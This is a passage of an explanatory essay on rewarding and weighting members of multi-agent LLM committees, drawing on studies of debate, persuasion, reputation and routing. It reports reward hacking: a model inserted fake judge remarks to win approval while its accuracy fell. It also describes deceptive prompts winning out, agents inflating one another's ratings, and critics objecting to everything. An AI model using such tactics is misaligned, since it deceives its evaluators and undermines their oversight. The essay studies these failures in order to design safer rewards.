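Rewarding a member for convincing a judge has a similar weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

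Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution largely prevented gaming of the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the known answers. The version with a critic was also designed to learn more slowly, which may explain part of the delay in gaming the judge, but not the higher peak.

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all the problems, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Models prompted to give wrong answers instead learned to solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win.

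Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) came closest to the copying example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They started with 35 debate prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a Qwen 2.5 model write variants of the rest. In one family, made up of deliberately bad prompts, they dropped the higher-rated half instead. One version of the experiment rated prompts by how often they persuaded a judge, and the other by how often pairs of prompts led the judge to the right answer.

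On new questions, judges were often at least as accurate with prompts selected for persuasion as with those selected for truth. This suggests that selecting for persuasion does not always lower accuracy. But in one run with the smallest model, deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations, and Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

Their design also protected the judge in ways a committee may not. Every prompt had to argue for both right and wrong answers, always against an opponent, and debaters could write at most 150 words per argument. Each family of prompts evolved separately, so deception prompts could not replace rationality prompts the way assertive members replace cautious ones in the example.

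Models may also win more often when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held. This helps a committee only when those beliefs are right, and it doesn't correct errors that all members share.

### Reputation scores

A committee can also change without training if a program gives more work or more weight to members with good reputations. In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another's contributions, ratings from agents with better reputations count for more, and agents with high reputations and low costs get priority for new tasks. Members that rate one another highly could therefore gain more work and more influence over later ratings.

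*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes penalizing dishonest ratings and giving agents that report honestly better access to future teams. It bases an agent's reputation on completion rate, timeliness, resources contributed and consistent records. An agent could do well on all four and still give bad advice, such as recommending the wrong supplier.

Members can also be scored on the team's result. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) divides each reward among the agents in proportion to their contributions and uses these shares to update their credibility. This favours accurate members if the reward depends on a right answer, but favours members that are good at winning approval if it depends on a manager's approval.

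Even a reputation based on accuracy needs a long record. If errors are independent, a member that is right 60% of the time will score at least as well as one that is right 75% of the time in about one in five comparisons of 20 questions each. With 100 questions, the chance falls to about 1%. A program that stops consulting members after a bad start will never collect the answers that could restore their reputations. It should therefore keep asking every member for a private answer, even if it does not always count that answer.

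### Choosing who speaks on each question

Routing methods decide which members exchange messages on a particular question. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, choose them by consensus and confidence:

1. Each agent answers alone. Its confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
2. The program groups agents with matching answers and makes the most confident agent in each group its leader.
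3. A formula predicts how much each leader would benefit from hearing each of the others, and the program removes the least promising links.
4. The leaders revise their answers, and a model combines the answers of all the agents into one.

Giving each answer one leader stops a large group from repeating itself, but the formula favours confident leaders. For leaders with different answers, confidence c in the receiving leader and confidence d in the sending one, the predicted benefit is

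4c(1 − c)d − 0.2(1 + 2c)/(2 + 2c + 2d) + 0.2(1 − c).

Suppose the leader for Alder is 90% confident and the leader for Birch is 60% confident. The predicted benefit of sending the Alder leader's argument to the Birch leader is 0.86, compared with 0.12 for the reverse. If the program keeps only the link with the higher predicted benefit, the Birch leader receives the case for Alder, but the Alder leader is not told about the late shipments. This is sensible if confidence tracks accuracy. If it doesn't, a confident leader who is wrong may not receive the argument that could correct the mistake.

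Ma and colleagues report that their method is much faster than ordinary debate and about as accurate. They also give the accuracy and running time of a vote among separate answers from one model, but they did not calculate its efficiency.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CONCAT | 65.0% | 41.7 s |
| | Debate | 65.4% | 93.8 s |
| | Vote among separate answers | 62.7% | 25.1 s |
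| Qwen2.5-14B | CONCAT | 86.0% | 30.2 s |
| | Debate | 85.3% | 60.4 s |
| | Vote among separate answers | 85.1% | 30.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-72B | CONCAT | 85.8% | 98.5 s |
| | Debate | 86.5% | 170.2 s |
| | Vote among separate answers | 87.0% | 91.5 s |

The vote was faster but less accurate with the smallest model, and both faster and more accurate with the largest. The benefit formula also contributed little. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy was 86.0% with the formula and 85.8% when links were removed at random, which took slightly less time. Choosing the leaders at random as well lowered accuracy to 84.7%, so picking confident leaders may have helped a little.

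CONCAT forms a new team for every question, so it does not show what happens when a committee keeps its most confident members. Such a committee would be closer to the copying example, except that members would be selected for confidence instead of winning.

A program can also learn, from questions with known answers, which links to keep. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) describes a scheme in which the reward for keeping a link is +2a if the receiving agent's answer goes from wrong to right and −2a if it goes from right to wrong. If the answer was already right, the reward for removing the link is +a. If the answer stays wrong, the reward for either choice is −a/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. The value of a is larger in later rounds. This rewards links that correct mistakes, whoever sent the message, though the program may learn to favour members that happened to do well on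 the training questions.

### Rewarding correctness, facts and dissent

A company can reward members for more than winning, but each alternative has its own loophole.

| Reward for | How a member could game it | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Copy the most accurate member | Score private first answers |
| Facts contributed | Split one fact into several, or post irrelevant ones | Score what the decision loses without the fact |
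| Useful dissent | Object to everything | Deduct points for objections that prove wrong |

Correctness is the best basis for judging members when the right answers become known, but scoring only their first answers gives a member no credit for a fact that helps the others. For example, the delivery member may often be wrong about the supplier and still be the only one that can report late shipments.

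Rewarding facts by replaying the discussion without them deals with padding, but it can misjudge facts whose effects depend on each other. Suppose the late shipments count against Alder only because its contract has no penalty for delay. Removing either fact changes the verdict, so both get full credit for the same correction. If two members post the same late shipments, removing one copy changes nothing, so neither member gets credit. The company could handle both cases by removing facts in groups and dividing the credit.

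Wrong objections need a penalty, just as correct ones need a reward. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more when the judge rejected solutions, and late in training it rarely conceded that one was correct. If a correct objection earns b points and a wrong one loses c, a member gains on average by objecting whenever its chance of being right exceeds c/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 25%, which suits a committee that can check objections easily. With b = c, it is 50%, which would stop members from raising many doubts worth checking.

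The coffee-machine maker could score members on their private first answers and, separately, on the facts they contribute that change decisions. Neither score would count arguments won. Before replacing a member, the company should run the old and new committees on the same past purchases, including some that only the old member got right. If the new committee agrees more often but gets more of those purchases wrong, the company should keep the old member.
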